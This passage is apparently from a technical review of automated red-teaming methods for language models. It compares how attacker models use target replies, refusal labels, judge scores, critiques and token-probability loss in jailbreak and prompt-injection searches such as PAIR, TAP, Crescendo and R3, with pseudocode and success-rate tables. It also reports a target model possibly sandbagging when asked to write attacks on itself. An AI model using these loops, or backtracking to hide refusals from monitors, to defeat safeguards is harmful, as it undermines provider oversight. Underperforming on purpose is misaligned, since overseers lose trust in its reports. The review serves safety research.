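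Summaries save space in a long conversation but lose the exact wording of the replies. This is reasonable in Crescendo, because the attacker builds on the target's latest answer and receives that answer in full. In AutoPI, the judge writes the summary, and its sentence about the failure is only as accurate as its reading of the agent's run.

More history can also do harm. Wei and colleagues took attacks that had failed after five turns on HarmBench and gave them five more turns from one of three starting points. The first column of results is for continuing from the whole failed conversation, the second is for returning to its highest-scoring turn, and the third is for returning to that turn with only the messages needed to recover its score.

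| Attack | Whole conversation | Back to the best turn | Best turn, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | +8.8 points | +10.5 points | +17.4 points |
| ActorBreaker | +14.2 points | +14.2 points | +19.2 points |

These are average gains in ASR over six targets, and the shortened history did best on every one. On GPT-5.6 Luna, X-Teaming's ASR rose from 13.8% to 22.0% with the whole conversation and to 33.9% with the shortened one. Old replies may distract the attacker, much as failed attempts may have anchored the attacker in the Gemini experiments. The results don't establish this, because shortening the conversation also removes text from the target's context, and that text may have been making the target more cautious. Finding the right length also takes extra queries, because the program has to replay the candidates against the target.

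An attacker that sees the target's replies won't necessarily use them well. PAIR's written self-assessment should help. In a test with Mixtral attacking Vicuna, Chao and colleagues removed the instruction to write it. Success fell from 93% to 87% of 100 behaviours, and the average number of queries per success rose from 13.0 to 14.7. These differences may be due to chance, though the researchers read them as a small benefit from step-by-step reasoning. By the usual formula, the 95% margin on the 6-point difference in success is about 8 points. The same attacker also scored 88% against the same target in the paper's main results, so two runs of the default method differed by nearly as much. Removing the example prompts from the instructions lowered success by 17 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

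The assessment ablation leaves the replies in place, so it gives little evidence of how much they help the attacker. A clean test would compare four attackers with the same query budget: one that sees both the reply and the score, one only the reply, one only the score, and one neither. Published ablations of that kind are hard to find. Crescendo's comparisons change the whole method and *MT-JailBench* changes a whole component, so neither isolates the effect of seeing the replies. The CoER arm that hid the agent's updated behaviour was inconclusive.

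The closest result concerns feedback from a defence. *Proteus* (2026) found that reducing that feedback to a single number lowered evasion from 80% to 60%, but it used only five starting cases.

The missing arms wouldn't be difficult to build. PyRIT's switch for score feedback already covers the reply-only arm. For the score-only arm, *ACEA* (2026) describes an arena in which the program generates and scores the target's reply even when a defence blocks the attack, but never delivers it, so the attacker can keep improving from the score alone.

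### The target's instructions and reasoning

A developer testing its own product can show the attacker much more than an outsider would see, including the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the target. An attacker that has read the system prompt knows which requests the target has been told to refuse, which tools the target has and whose instructions it should trust. Without the prompt, the attacker has to infer all this from the target's replies. *MT-JailBench*, like AutoPI, withholds the system prompt, which puts its attacker closer to the position of most real attackers.

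OpenAI gave GPT‑Red an intermediate level of access when it used the model to attack a production system called Vendy. GPT‑Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on before attacking the real one. A well-informed outsider might have similar access. The test doesn't measure how much knowing Vendy's instructions helped, because the attacker could have learned the same things by practising in the simulation.

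Visible reasoning is the text that some models write before they answer. It can reveal whether the target noticed an attack or never considered the planted text, even when the final reply would look the same. A possible drawback is that reading this reasoning would presumably help the attacker imitate it. OpenAI describes attacks in which planted text imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target mistakes the attacker's command for its own conclusion.

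### Asking the target why an attack failed

Kang and colleagues use this private information without giving all of it to the attacker. After a failed attempt, their program keeps the target's session open and asks the target at what point the attack stopped working, which instruction, constraint or observation was responsible, and what would have to change. The program passes only this diagnosis to a separate attacker, which combines it with the last attempt and the history of earlier ones. The program then resets the environment and tries again. Unlike AutoPI's judge, the target may also suggest a fix.

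Kang and colleagues compared three ways of assigning diagnosis and attack. They used simulated telecom, workflow, customer-management and coding systems, in which a program checks the resulting state for the harmful outcome. The targets were agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, and the same model filled every role within each comparison. They tested prompt injection and "direct misuse", in which the user gives the malicious instruction.

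| Who diagnoses, who attacks | Direct misuse | Prompt injection | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critic, separate attacker | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target, separate attacker | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target, target | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

The target's diagnosis added 5.9 points overall and 7.4 points for prompt injection, where failures depend more on tools and outside content. Having the target also write the next attack lowered the score by 17 points.

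Much of that loss came from refusals, which rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8%. In one GPT-5.1 set-up, they rose from almost none to 84.0%. In another, the target refused only 3.6% of tasks, yet success on direct misuse still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. There the target apparently wrote weaker new attacks than its own diagnosis should have allowed. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but do not claim to have shown a motive.

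A further experiment tested why the target's diagnosis is better by removing only the reasoning from the target's session before asking for the diagnosis.

| Target | Threat | ASR with reasoning | ASR without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct misuse | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompt injection | 31% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | Direct misuse | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | Prompt injection | 82% | 67% |

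The attacker never reads the reasoning, but it does better when the diagnosis draws on that reasoning. This suggests that the advantage comes from the information available to the critic, and perhaps not from any special self-knowledge. If so, a separate critic that received the full session, including the reasoning, should do about as well. None of the three arrangements includes such a critic.

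The size of the effect is hard to determine. Kang and colleagues list the attack budget, the task counts and the number of runs among the details still to be specified, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The totals also don't fit the breakdown. For direct misuse, the target's diagnosis gained 1.0 point with Gemini and 5.7 and 9.8 points in the two GPT-5.1 set-ups. For the overall gain to be 2.9 points, Gemini would have to supply about 60% of the tasks, and the starting rate could then be no higher than 58%, well below the 73.1% in the table. The totals therefore can't be averages over the same mix of tasks in both arms. The rates in the reasoning experiment also don't match the main results for the same GPT-5.1 set-up, which were 85.5% for direct misuse and 66.1% for prompt injection.

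The direction of the effect looks more reliable. The target's diagnosis beat the separate critic's in all six combinations of set-up and threat, and again in four smaller tests with GPT-5.5, by 5.0 to 11.3 points. The penalty for letting the target write the attacks is less consistent. With GPT-5.5 it ranged from 2.4 to 10.6 points, and in three of the four tests a target that did both jobs outperformed the separate critic and attacker.

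## Telling the attacker about refusals

A refusal is only one way an attempt can produce nothing harmful. The target may refuse but supply something safe instead, or it may take the request to mean something harmless. An external filter may stop the exchange, or the target may try to comply but lack the ability. These can look alike in a log, but they call for different next steps.

### Five kinds of failed attempt

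A plain refusal shows that the target recognised the request, at least in that wording, but many refusals are not plain. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal as an intermediate signal, not the verdict, because a reply can open with a refusal and still contain material that advances the harmful aim. The coding scheme in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) records whether a reply had begun to comply before it declined. An attacker that receives only the word "refused" might abandon an attempt that had partly worked.

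*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, separates refusals in which the target only offers an alternative from those in which it also carries out the alternative in the same reply. The second kind is more informative because it shows how much the target will write about the subject.

A harmless reinterpretation contains no refusal. In the short-story example, the target may have deliberately left out the forbidden part, in which case a safeguard worked. It may also have missed the hidden request, in which case the attack never tested a safeguard.

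When a filter blocks an attempt, it matters whether it blocked the input or the output. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) sorts every attempt into one of four outcomes: answered, refused by the model, blocked at input or blocked at output. After an input block, the attempt provides no evidence about the model, because the model never received the prompt. An output block means that the model wrote an answer which the filter classified as harmful. If that classification was correct, the model's own training had failed and only the filter prevented the harm.

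Merging these outcomes can badly distort results. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), which measures ability rather than safety, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through, so counting the blocks as wrong answers would make a strong model look very weak. In red-teaming, counting blocks as refusals would wrongly attribute the filter's effect to the model.

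Technical errors can also mislead the attacker if they are reported as refusals. The keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts both provider blocks and API errors as refusals. This is reasonable for counting jailbreaks, since neither is a jailbreak. But if the attacker received these labels as feedback, it would rewrite a message because a connection had dropped. Researchers seem not to have measured how much an attacker gains when a system reveals which of its safeguards blocked a request.

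### Success, Reject and Failure

*Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels to separate refusal from inability in agents that act on a computer. The attacker disguises an unsafe operation as routine software testing, and the target agent runs in an isolated sandbox. A program then checks for evidence of the operation, such as changed files or particular tool calls. If it finds the evidence, the label is Success, whatever the agent wrote in its reply. Otherwise, the label is Reject if the agent refused and Failure if it didn't.

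The label decides which part of the prompt the attacker rewrites. After a Reject, it changes the stated purpose of the task, and after a Failure, the procedure or the set-up. The unsafe operation itself has to stay the same. The five kinds of failed attempt fit the labels only roughly:

| What happened | Label it would get | Sensible next step for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| The target refused | Reject | Present the same request differently |
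| The target refused and supplied a safe alternative | Reject | Start from what it was willing to discuss |
| The target did something harmless instead | Failure | Check the record for signs that it noticed the request |
| A filter blocked the exchange | None of its own | Test the model and the filter separately |
| The target tried and was unable | Failure | Repeat the test with a more capable target |

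An agent's inability to carry out an unsafe operation can hide a weak safeguard. In one configuration, an agent built on GPT-4.1 received the unsafe operations as written descriptions. When asked directly, it refused 89.3% of them and carried out 3.2%. Under the full attack, refusals fell to 1.9% and successes rose to 43.4%, while Failures rose from 7.5% to 54.7%. Ge and colleagues argue that a high Failure rate reflects limited ability and shouldn't count as security. That is plausible, but the label also covers cases where the agent quietly did something safer, so a tester would have to read some of the records to know which happened.

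They also tested the two kinds of feedback separately on an agent built on GPT-4o. This agent already carried out 60.4% of the operations when asked directly.

| Feedback available to the attacker | Reject | Failure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 31.3% | 61.1% |
| Refusal feedback only | 3.7% | 6.3% | 90.0% |
| Failure feedback only | 11.1% | 3.7% | 85.2% |
| Both | 0.0% | 6.3% | 93.7% |

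These gains are too large for Ge and colleagues' explanation that each kind of feedback repairs its own kind of failure. Without feedback, 7.6% of the operations ended in a refusal, so repairing refusals could have added at most 7.6 points, but refusal feedback added 29. Most of that probably came from extra attempts, because the arm without feedback seems to stop after one disguised prompt, while the others allow two rounds of up to four rewrites each. The arms may also have tested different operations, since the percentages without feedback fit a total of 750, the full benchmark, and those with feedback fit a total of 270. A cleaner test would give every arm the same number of rewrites and hide or shuffle the labels in one arm.

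### Backtracking

In a multi-turn attack, a refusal left in the conversation may make the target more likely to refuse again. Backtracking deletes the refused exchange. This is possible because most model APIs have the client send the whole conversation with each request, so the client can leave messages out. When a chat interface didn't allow editing, Russinovich and colleagues had to restart their manual attacks. With an agent, the program must also undo whatever the agent did. Ge and colleagues use a fresh sandbox for each run.

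After backtracking, the target has no record of the refused exchange, but designers can choose whether the attacker keeps one. Crescendo marks the question as refused or filtered in the attacker's log, and according to the published algorithm, the attacker's next call also receives the refusal as the latest reply. A simpler program would give the attacker the same shortened conversation as the target. The attacker could then send nearly the same message again, because its input would not show that the first attempt had failed.

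Backtracking uses queries, so a generous query allowance can make an attack look better than it is. *MT-JailBench* compared each attack's original settings with a limit of three retries per turn and ten messages in total, with no restarts. The success rate of Chain of Attack, which can backtrack repeatedly, fell from 81.1% to 45.9% on GPT-5, according to its own judge. Crescendo's rate was nearly the same under both settings, at 24.1% and 24.8%.

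A refusal may not be the best trigger for a retry. *MT-JailBench* combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's methods for revising messages and deciding when to retry, which respond to a graded score. The hybrid beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 targets. Ordinary Crescendo did better on the other two, both Claude models.

### R3: an attacker that remembers rejected turns

In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a multi-turn attacker called R3 around this asymmetry. The attacker writes each message from the task, the turn number and a short summary maintained by a separate "state" model, and never reads the full conversation. The summary covers progress so far, what the target has disclosed, the number of refusals and the reasons for them, which framings worked, and signs of hesitation, but includes no verbatim dialogue.

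A judge reads each reply and returns a success flag, a risk score from 0 to 100 and a brief explanation. One turn then runs as follows:

```
P ← attacker(task, summary, turn number)
R ← target(conversation + P)
success, risk, reason ← judge(task, R)
if success: stop
if risk ≤ best and retries remain:
    discard P and R                      # the target loses the exchange
else:
    conversation ← conversation + P + R
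    best ← risk
summary ← update(summary, P, R, success, risk, reason)   # runs in both cases
```

In R3, "rejected" means the program discarded the turn. This is broader than Ge and colleagues' Reject label, because the program also discards a compliant answer that fails to raise the score. The program rejected about half of all attempts. Each run allows ten retries, after which the program accepts every turn.

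Novikova and colleagues compared R3 with Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks, GOAT and ActorAttack. Every method could send at most 20 messages to the target per run, including those later deleted. The tests used 90 tasks from HarmBench and the 15 tasks from the original Crescendo paper. These are the HarmBench results for five runs per task, with Mistral Large as the attacker:

| Target | R3 | GOAT | ActorAttack | Crescendo |
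|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.2% | 15.6% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.1% | 8.9% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.8% | 13.3% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21.1% | 4.4% | 12.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 26.7% | 13.3% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16.7% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 2.2% |

On three of the six targets, a single run of R3 beat five runs of every rival, so extra sampling can't explain its lead there. With the weaker Mistral Small as the attacker, R3 still reached 36.7% on GPT-4o. The headline gain of "up to 53%" was measured on the 15 Crescendo tasks against ActorAttack, the weakest rival on the targets where that gain occurred. Against the best rival on each target, the largest gain is 33 points.

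Each ablation removes the rejection step, the memory or the summary. Novikova and colleagues ran the ablations against Llama-3 8B on the Crescendo tasks and against GPT-4o on HarmBench, then averaged the two success rates.

| Version | Rejected exchange in the target's context | What the attacker knows about it | ASR@5 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R3 | Removed | An entry in the summary | 51.1% | 6,092 |
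| Rejection remembered, no summary | Removed | The judge's explanation | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Rejection forgotten, no summary | Removed | Nothing | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| No rejection | Every turn stays | Every turn is in the summary | 35.6% | 6,201 |

Deleting failed turns without keeping a record of them did no better than leaving them in place. Giving the attacker the judge's explanation recovered 12.2 of the 15 points lost, so having some record of the failure seems to matter much more than the compact summary. The explanation also includes the judge's reasons, so part of the gain may come from those and not just from knowing what failed. The experiment has no version with neither rejection nor memory, so it can't show whether either would help a little on its own.

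### How much of the gain memory explains

The paper's abstract attributes most of R3's gains to remembering rejected turns. This fits the ablations alone but not the comparison with other methods. GOAT, the best competing method, averages 17.8% on the same two tests with the same attacker model. The full version of R3 scores 33 points higher than GOAT, and R3 without memory of rejected turns still scores 18 points higher. Memory therefore accounts for a little under half of R3's lead.

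The rest may come partly from weak baselines. Novikova and colleagues describe the original Crescendo as discarding its refused questions, so the attacker in their Crescendo baseline receives only the shortened conversation. The original in fact keeps those questions, and it also gives its attacker examples of successful conversations, which their version lacks. Their baseline reached 6.7% on GPT-4o after five runs, whereas *MT-JailBench* measured 67.3% for its own version of Crescendo with at most ten messages. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the attacker models, judges and task selections differ, but a tenfold gap suggests that the baseline was far from Crescendo at its best.

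The ablation is also small. Because the average gives both benchmarks equal weight, a changed result on one of the 15 Crescendo tasks moves it by 3.3 points, more than the difference between the summary and the judge's explanation. The effect of memory is 15 points in the paper's table, though its discussion says 20. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 18 or 19 points for the 15-point effect, depending on how the loss divides between the benchmarks. As with CoER, a paired test might be more sensitive, but the table reports only averages. Memory probably helps, since both versions with memory and rejection did better than the one with rejection but no memory, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

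All the targets and both attacker models date from 2024. Novikova and colleagues left out newer ones because of the cost. A current attacker may make better use of a raw transcript, and a current target may be protected by filters that return no reply to learn from. Novikova and colleagues also suggest that the provider could keep its own record of refused exchanges. This would remove the asymmetry, because deleting a message would no longer hide it from the target or a monitor.

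The risk score worked much like a refusal notice, mainly showing the attacker whether the target had begun to engage. On HarmBench, conversations that had left the 0–20 band were two to five times as likely to succeed later as those still in it, but higher scores added little.

### Drifting towards harmless requests

An attacker can easily avoid refusals by asking for nothing objectionable. When Feng and colleagues rewarded a version of SEMA's attacker whenever the target didn't refuse, it learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The target never refused, and the judge found no successful attacks.

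Existing attacks can drift in the same way without such a reward. Against the open model GPT-oss-20B on HarmBench, Feng and colleagues scored the same conversations with a refusal detector and two judges of harmful content:

| Attack | Not refused | Successful, general LLM judge | Successful, HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 91.7% | 3.2% | 14.1% |
| Crescendo | 64.8% | 15.1% | 35.2% |
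| SEMA | 57.9% | 15.1% | 39.0% |

ActorAttack looks best by the first measure and worst by the other two. In one case it started by asking for help with identity theft and ended by asking how a famous fraudster had influenced security practices. A memory of past failures can encourage this drift. In R3's unsuccessful runs, the attacker kept changing the subject, and the summary recorded the new topic as the promising direction.

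Agents can also refuse less often because the attack has become incoherent. Ge and colleagues adapted three older jailbreak methods to coding agents and found that they often lowered the refusal rate with little or no increase in unsafe actions. On one weaker model, the LLM-Fuzzer method brought refusals close to zero, but far fewer attacks succeeded.

The usual remedy is to make the reward depend on the original objective. SEMA scores the final reply from 0 to 1 for alignment with that objective (A), risk (K) and detail (D), and combines them as

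$$\text{reward}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,A\,(K+D).$$

Because A multiplies the rest, a detailed answer to the wrong question gets almost no reward. When Feng and colleagues removed A, replies became less likely to be refusals, but average success fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) applies the same idea to the attacker's prompt, which gets almost no reward if it departs from the objective, however fluent it is. An attacker that only follows instructions needs a similar check, because otherwise it gets the same notice that the target didn't refuse whether its attack succeeded or abandoned the objective.

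## Giving the attacker the judge's score or comments

A refusal notice covers only one kind of failure. A judge can assess every reply against the objective, and the designer can choose how much of that assessment the attacker sees.

| Feedback | What it can add after a failed attempt |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Nothing more, if the search stops at the first pass |
| Score from 1 to 10 | How close the attempt came, in the judge's opinion |
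| Scores on several dimensions | Whether the reply was off the subject, vague or incomplete |
| Written explanation | What went wrong, and perhaps what to change |
| Loss from token probabilities | How close the target came to complying, even if it refused |
| Forecast | Whether the conversation is heading towards a success |

Much of the judge's feedback overlaps with the target's reply, which most attackers also see. An experiment that changes this feedback often changes the judge's other roles in the search too.

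### TAP

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR's single line of attempts into a tree. In their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker writes several alternative prompts at each step, and the program decides which ones to develop further. With their default settings, it works like this:

```
branches ← one empty history
repeat up to 10 times:
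    for each branch: attacker writes 4 new prompts from its history
    delete every prompt that no longer asks for objective O   # off-topic check
    for each remaining prompt P:
        R ← target(P)
        S ← judge(O, R)                  # from 1 to 10
        if S = 10: return P
        add (P, R, S) to the history of P's branch
    keep the 10 branches with the highest S
return failure
```

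TAP includes the score in the history the attacker reads, ends the search when a prompt scores 10, and ranks attempts by score to decide which ones the attacker continues from. Attempts that are kept retain their whole history, but a low-scoring prompt may be dropped, and the attacker then can't learn from it. The same judge model also checks whether each prompt is off-topic, reading only the prompt and answering yes or no. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one new prompt per step and no pruning.

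Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. Against GPT-4 Turbo, then the strongest commercial model, TAP succeeded on 84% of the requests and PAIR on 44%. GPT-4 both scored replies during the attacks and determined these final success rates. When the researchers labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, TAP's rate fell to 76% and PAIR's rose to 58%.

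They then changed parts of TAP, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Version | ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP, scores from 1 to 10 | 84% | 22.5 |
| Full TAP, pass-or-fail scores | 86% | 23.4 |
| No off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching made the largest difference. The version without it follows a single chain of prompts and so makes fewer queries. Mehrotra and colleagues ran it 40 times per request to compensate, but it still fell 36 points short. The margin of error on that gap is about 17 points by the usual formula.

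Without the off-topic check, TAP used more than twice as many queries and its success rate fell by 12 points, though that drop is within the 16-point margin of error. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that off-topic prompts can fill all ten places and push out the prompts that still pursue the objective. This is the same drift towards harmless requests, and the program can make it worse by selecting prompts that have drifted.

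The pass-or-fail version of TAP gives the best evidence on whether finer scores help. Every failure gets the same score, so the attacker learns nothing from the score, as in PAIR's main experiments, and the program has to choose its ten branches arbitrarily. TAP still succeeded on one more request than it did with the full scale. The margin of error is about 14 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from finer scores.

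GPT-4 Turbo may also have been too easy a target for the scores to matter. TAP can't prune by score until the second round, after up to 20 queries, and the average search took only 22.5 queries. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP needed 116 queries on average and succeeded 60% of the time. Scores would have had more time to guide the search there, but Mehrotra and colleagues tried the pass-or-fail version only on GPT-4 Turbo.

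### Changing the judge

Mehrotra and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 as the in-loop judge, while continuing to measure success by GPT-4's standard. The results look like strong evidence that good feedback is essential:

| In-loop judge | ASR on GPT-4 Turbo | Average queries | Off-topic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 22.5 | Yes |
| Llama Guard | 26% | 78.7 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4% | 4.4 | Yes |
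| Keyword check for refusals | 4% | 5.6 | No |

GPT-3.5 and the keyword check gave the attacker hardly any feedback. They wrongly reported successes, which ended the search after about five queries, and TAP's first round alone can use four of those. Their low scores show the effect of stopping too soon.

Llama Guard let the search run for much longer, but it changed several things at once. It can't check whether a prompt is off-topic, its safe-or-unsafe verdicts can't rank the failures, and a reply can be unsafe without fulfilling the objective. The lack of a graded score is unlikely to explain the drop, since TAP did just as well with pass-or-fail verdicts from GPT-4. The accuracy of the verdicts and their effect on stopping and pruning are more plausible causes. (The next section covers judge errors in more detail.)

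A cleaner comparison comes from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They ran four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were harder to break. Panfilov and colleagues express the capability gap between an attacker with score a and a target with score t as

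$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and fit a curve for each target. The median curve, which leaves out a few unusually robust early Llama models, is

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}}=1.73\,\delta-0.79.$$

It predicts an ASR of about 31% when attacker and target are equally capable. The prediction falls to about 8% if the attacker scores 60% on MMLU-Pro and the target 80%, and rises to 71% if those scores are reversed.

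In those experiments each attacker also acted as its own judge, so a stronger attacker came with a stronger judge. To separate the two, Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and changed only the judge. A held-out judge assessed every reply. Each attacker succeeded at least once in 25 prompts on nearly the same share of requests, whichever judge guided it. But when only the prompt that the guiding judge rated highest was counted, the share rose with that judge's capability.

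Better judges were therefore better at recognising successful prompts, but their feedback didn't help the attacker write more of them. This is compatible with the sharp drop in TAP's success rate with GPT-3.5 as the judge. A judge that ends the search after five queries prevents later successes, whereas Panfilov and colleagues counted every success, including those the in-loop judge had missed.

They conclude that expensive judges are unnecessary inside the loop. That may be too broad, since both attackers tested were small models, which may be bad at using scores. Every version also had a judge and showed the attacker the target's replies, so the experiment measures how much a better score helps but doesn't test what happens without one.

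### Scores on several dimensions

Two failed attacks can both deserve a 4 for different reasons. One reply may be vague, while the other answers only half the request. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents JSB (Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit), an attack designed to use such differences. Its judge is Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In a single call, Jev assesses how the reply handled the request (seven options, such as refusing, deflecting or complying) and how relevant, specific and complete the reply was.

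JSB's overall score is the probability that the target engaged with the request multiplied by the specificity of the reply, scaled from 0 to 1:

$$m=P_{\mathrm{engage}}\times S.$$

Suppose Jev assigns a 90% probability that the target engaged, but rates the content 1 out of 3 for specificity. Then m is 0.3, which JSB converts to a 4 on PAIR's 1-to-10 scale. The search stops once m reaches 0.7.

The attacker gets the target's reply, the converted score, one sentence about the main weakness and an instruction on what to do next, but not the separate scores. A program chooses the instruction. If the score has improved and the target is engaging, the program tells the attacker to keep its approach and work on specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. Otherwise, it assigns a strategy the attacker hasn't tried. Once a line of attack has used up all its strategies, the program restarts it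 from the best attempt anywhere in the search.

Tan and colleagues reran PAIR and TAP for comparison, along with AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that draws on a library of strategies learned earlier. The tests used 100 requests, with Mixtral as the attacker and a limit of ten queries:

| Target | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | JSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% | 22% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 15% | 4% | 19% |
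| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 67% | 44% | 78% |

PAIR and TAP can still break small current models, though Claude Haiku 5.5 resists them well. Raising the limit to 40 queries brought the success rates against Haiku to 31% for JSB and 25% for TAP. JSB's lead over TAP is within the margin of error on each of the three targets, but JSB came first in all 13 combinations of target and request set, including those with open models, so it is probably a better attack overall.

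The study doesn't show whether richer feedback is the reason. JSB adds a diagnosis, a set of strategies and new rules for switching and restarting to PAIR, and uses a different judge, but Tan and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing each change separately. PAIR and TAP used GPT-4o mini as their judge, so even their plain scores came from a different model than JSB's.

For each request, the attack's own in-loop judge chose one prompt to submit to the held-out judge. A better in-loop judge could therefore also raise the success rate just by choosing better, as Panfilov and colleagues found.

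With so few queries, feedback also had little chance to help. JSB runs six lines of attack in parallel. If they take turns, six of its ten prompts are first attempts, and only four are written with any feedback. With a limit of five queries, none would be, yet JSB already led its strongest rival by 12 to 14 points on three open models. That lead would have to come from its starting strategies or from Jev's choice of which prompt to submit. PAIR may have used no feedback at all, since it ran 30 parallel streams and its first ten queries could all be first attempts.

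Tan and colleagues could isolate the effect of the diagnosis by replacing Jev's sentence to the attacker with a fixed one, while still using Jev for stopping, switching and choosing the final prompt. Running PAIR with Jev as its judge would show how much the better score contributes.

*MEEA* (2025) tests extra scoring dimensions separately, though in a search program. The program improves a series of prompts by simulated annealing, which makes small random changes and occasionally accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck. It rates each version by a jailbreak judge's score, semantic similarity and toxicity.

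| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Search guided by all three signals | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Search guided by the judge's score alone | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| No search, only the initial prompts | 75.1% | 71.6% |

The search gained only 1 point over the initial prompts on Llama and 5 on GPT-4 when it used the judge's score alone. Adding the similarity and toxicity scores gained about 18 more points on each model, probably because most small changes to a prompt don't change the judge's score but can still change the other two. A program used the extra scores to choose between versions, so the result is little evidence of whether a language model would benefit from reading them.

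### Written comments

Unlike scores, a written comment can directly identify the cause of a failure. Its content seems to matter, since Kang and colleagues found that the same attacker did better with the target's own diagnosis than with a separate critic's.

In R3, the judge's explanation may have helped partly just by showing the attacker which turns had failed. Neither study directly compares an attacker that sees a score with one that sees a comment on the same failures.

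Comments may be especially useful to weak attackers. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with the weaker Vicuna-13B as the attacker against the open model Qwen2.5-7B, JSB's success rate fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR's from 57% to 37%. JSB's attacker doesn't need to interpret its score, because the program gives it instructions on what to improve. JSB's ready-made strategies could also explain the difference.

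### Loss from token probabilities

If the target refuses every attempt, a judge may give them all the lowest score. The target's token probabilities can still separate them. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, take an opening sentence y that would indicate compliance and measure how unlikely the target is to start its reply with it:

$$L(P)=-\sum_{i}\ln p(y_i\mid P,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

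Here y_i is the i-th token of the opening and P is the attacker's prompt. Suppose one prompt gives the opening a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a thousand. The target will almost certainly not produce the opening in either case, but the loss is 13.8 for the first prompt and 6.9 for the second, which shows that the second came closer.

Sabbaghi and colleagues convert this loss into written advice. In each round, the attacker writes 16 prompts from its current instructions, and a program sorts them by loss. A second model reads a sample of eight in order and explains what the better ones have in common. A third model uses that explanation to revise the attacker's instructions. The program produces eight revisions, scores each by the lowest loss among the resulting prompts, and continues from the best set of instructions so far.

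The models never see the loss itself. In early trials, Sabbaghi and colleagues attached the loss values to prompts in random order, and weak models couldn't sort the prompts correctly, apparently because so much text separated the numbers. The precise scores were therefore of little use to these models until a program had ranked the prompts.

On 50 tasks from HarmBench, the method beat PAIR and TAP on four of five open targets and tied with TAP at 100% on the fifth. Against Llama-3-8B, its success rate was 88% with Mixtral as the attacker, compared with 76% for TAP and 66% for PAIR. With Vicuna as the attacker, it was 64%, compared with 18% for TAP and 20% for PAIR. As with JSB, the weaker attacker gained most from having the feedback interpreted for it.

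The method also uses more computation. Sabbaghi and colleagues count 240 queries per task, but the target has to process about 1,900 more prompts to calculate the loss. If these count as queries, the total is more than 2,000, compared with 90 for the standard version of PAIR.

The most useful experiment on feedback changes only the order of the prompts shown to the model that writes the advice. The program still uses the true loss to choose which instructions to develop, so stopping and selection work as before. Against a hardened version of Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded on all ten tasks with the correct order, five with the order reversed and four with the prompts shuffled.

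This experiment separates what the attacker learns from what the search selects, unlike TAP's judge swap and JSB's comparison. But it probably favours feedback too much, because Sabbaghi and colleagues chose tasks on which the correct order had already succeeded after more than one round. Rerunning the correct order might not succeed on all ten tasks. If it succeeded on seven, the difference from four or five could easily be chance.

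The loss is available only to someone who can read the target's token probabilities, such as its developer or anyone testing an open model. For closed models, Sabbaghi and colleagues optimised prompts against three open models together, then sent all the prompts they had collected to the closed target. The prompts succeeded on 56% of tasks with o1-preview, compared with 20% for TAP. The attacker had learned a good deal from the open models, but it wrote these prompts without seeing any of o1-preview's responses.

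### Forecasting where the conversation is heading

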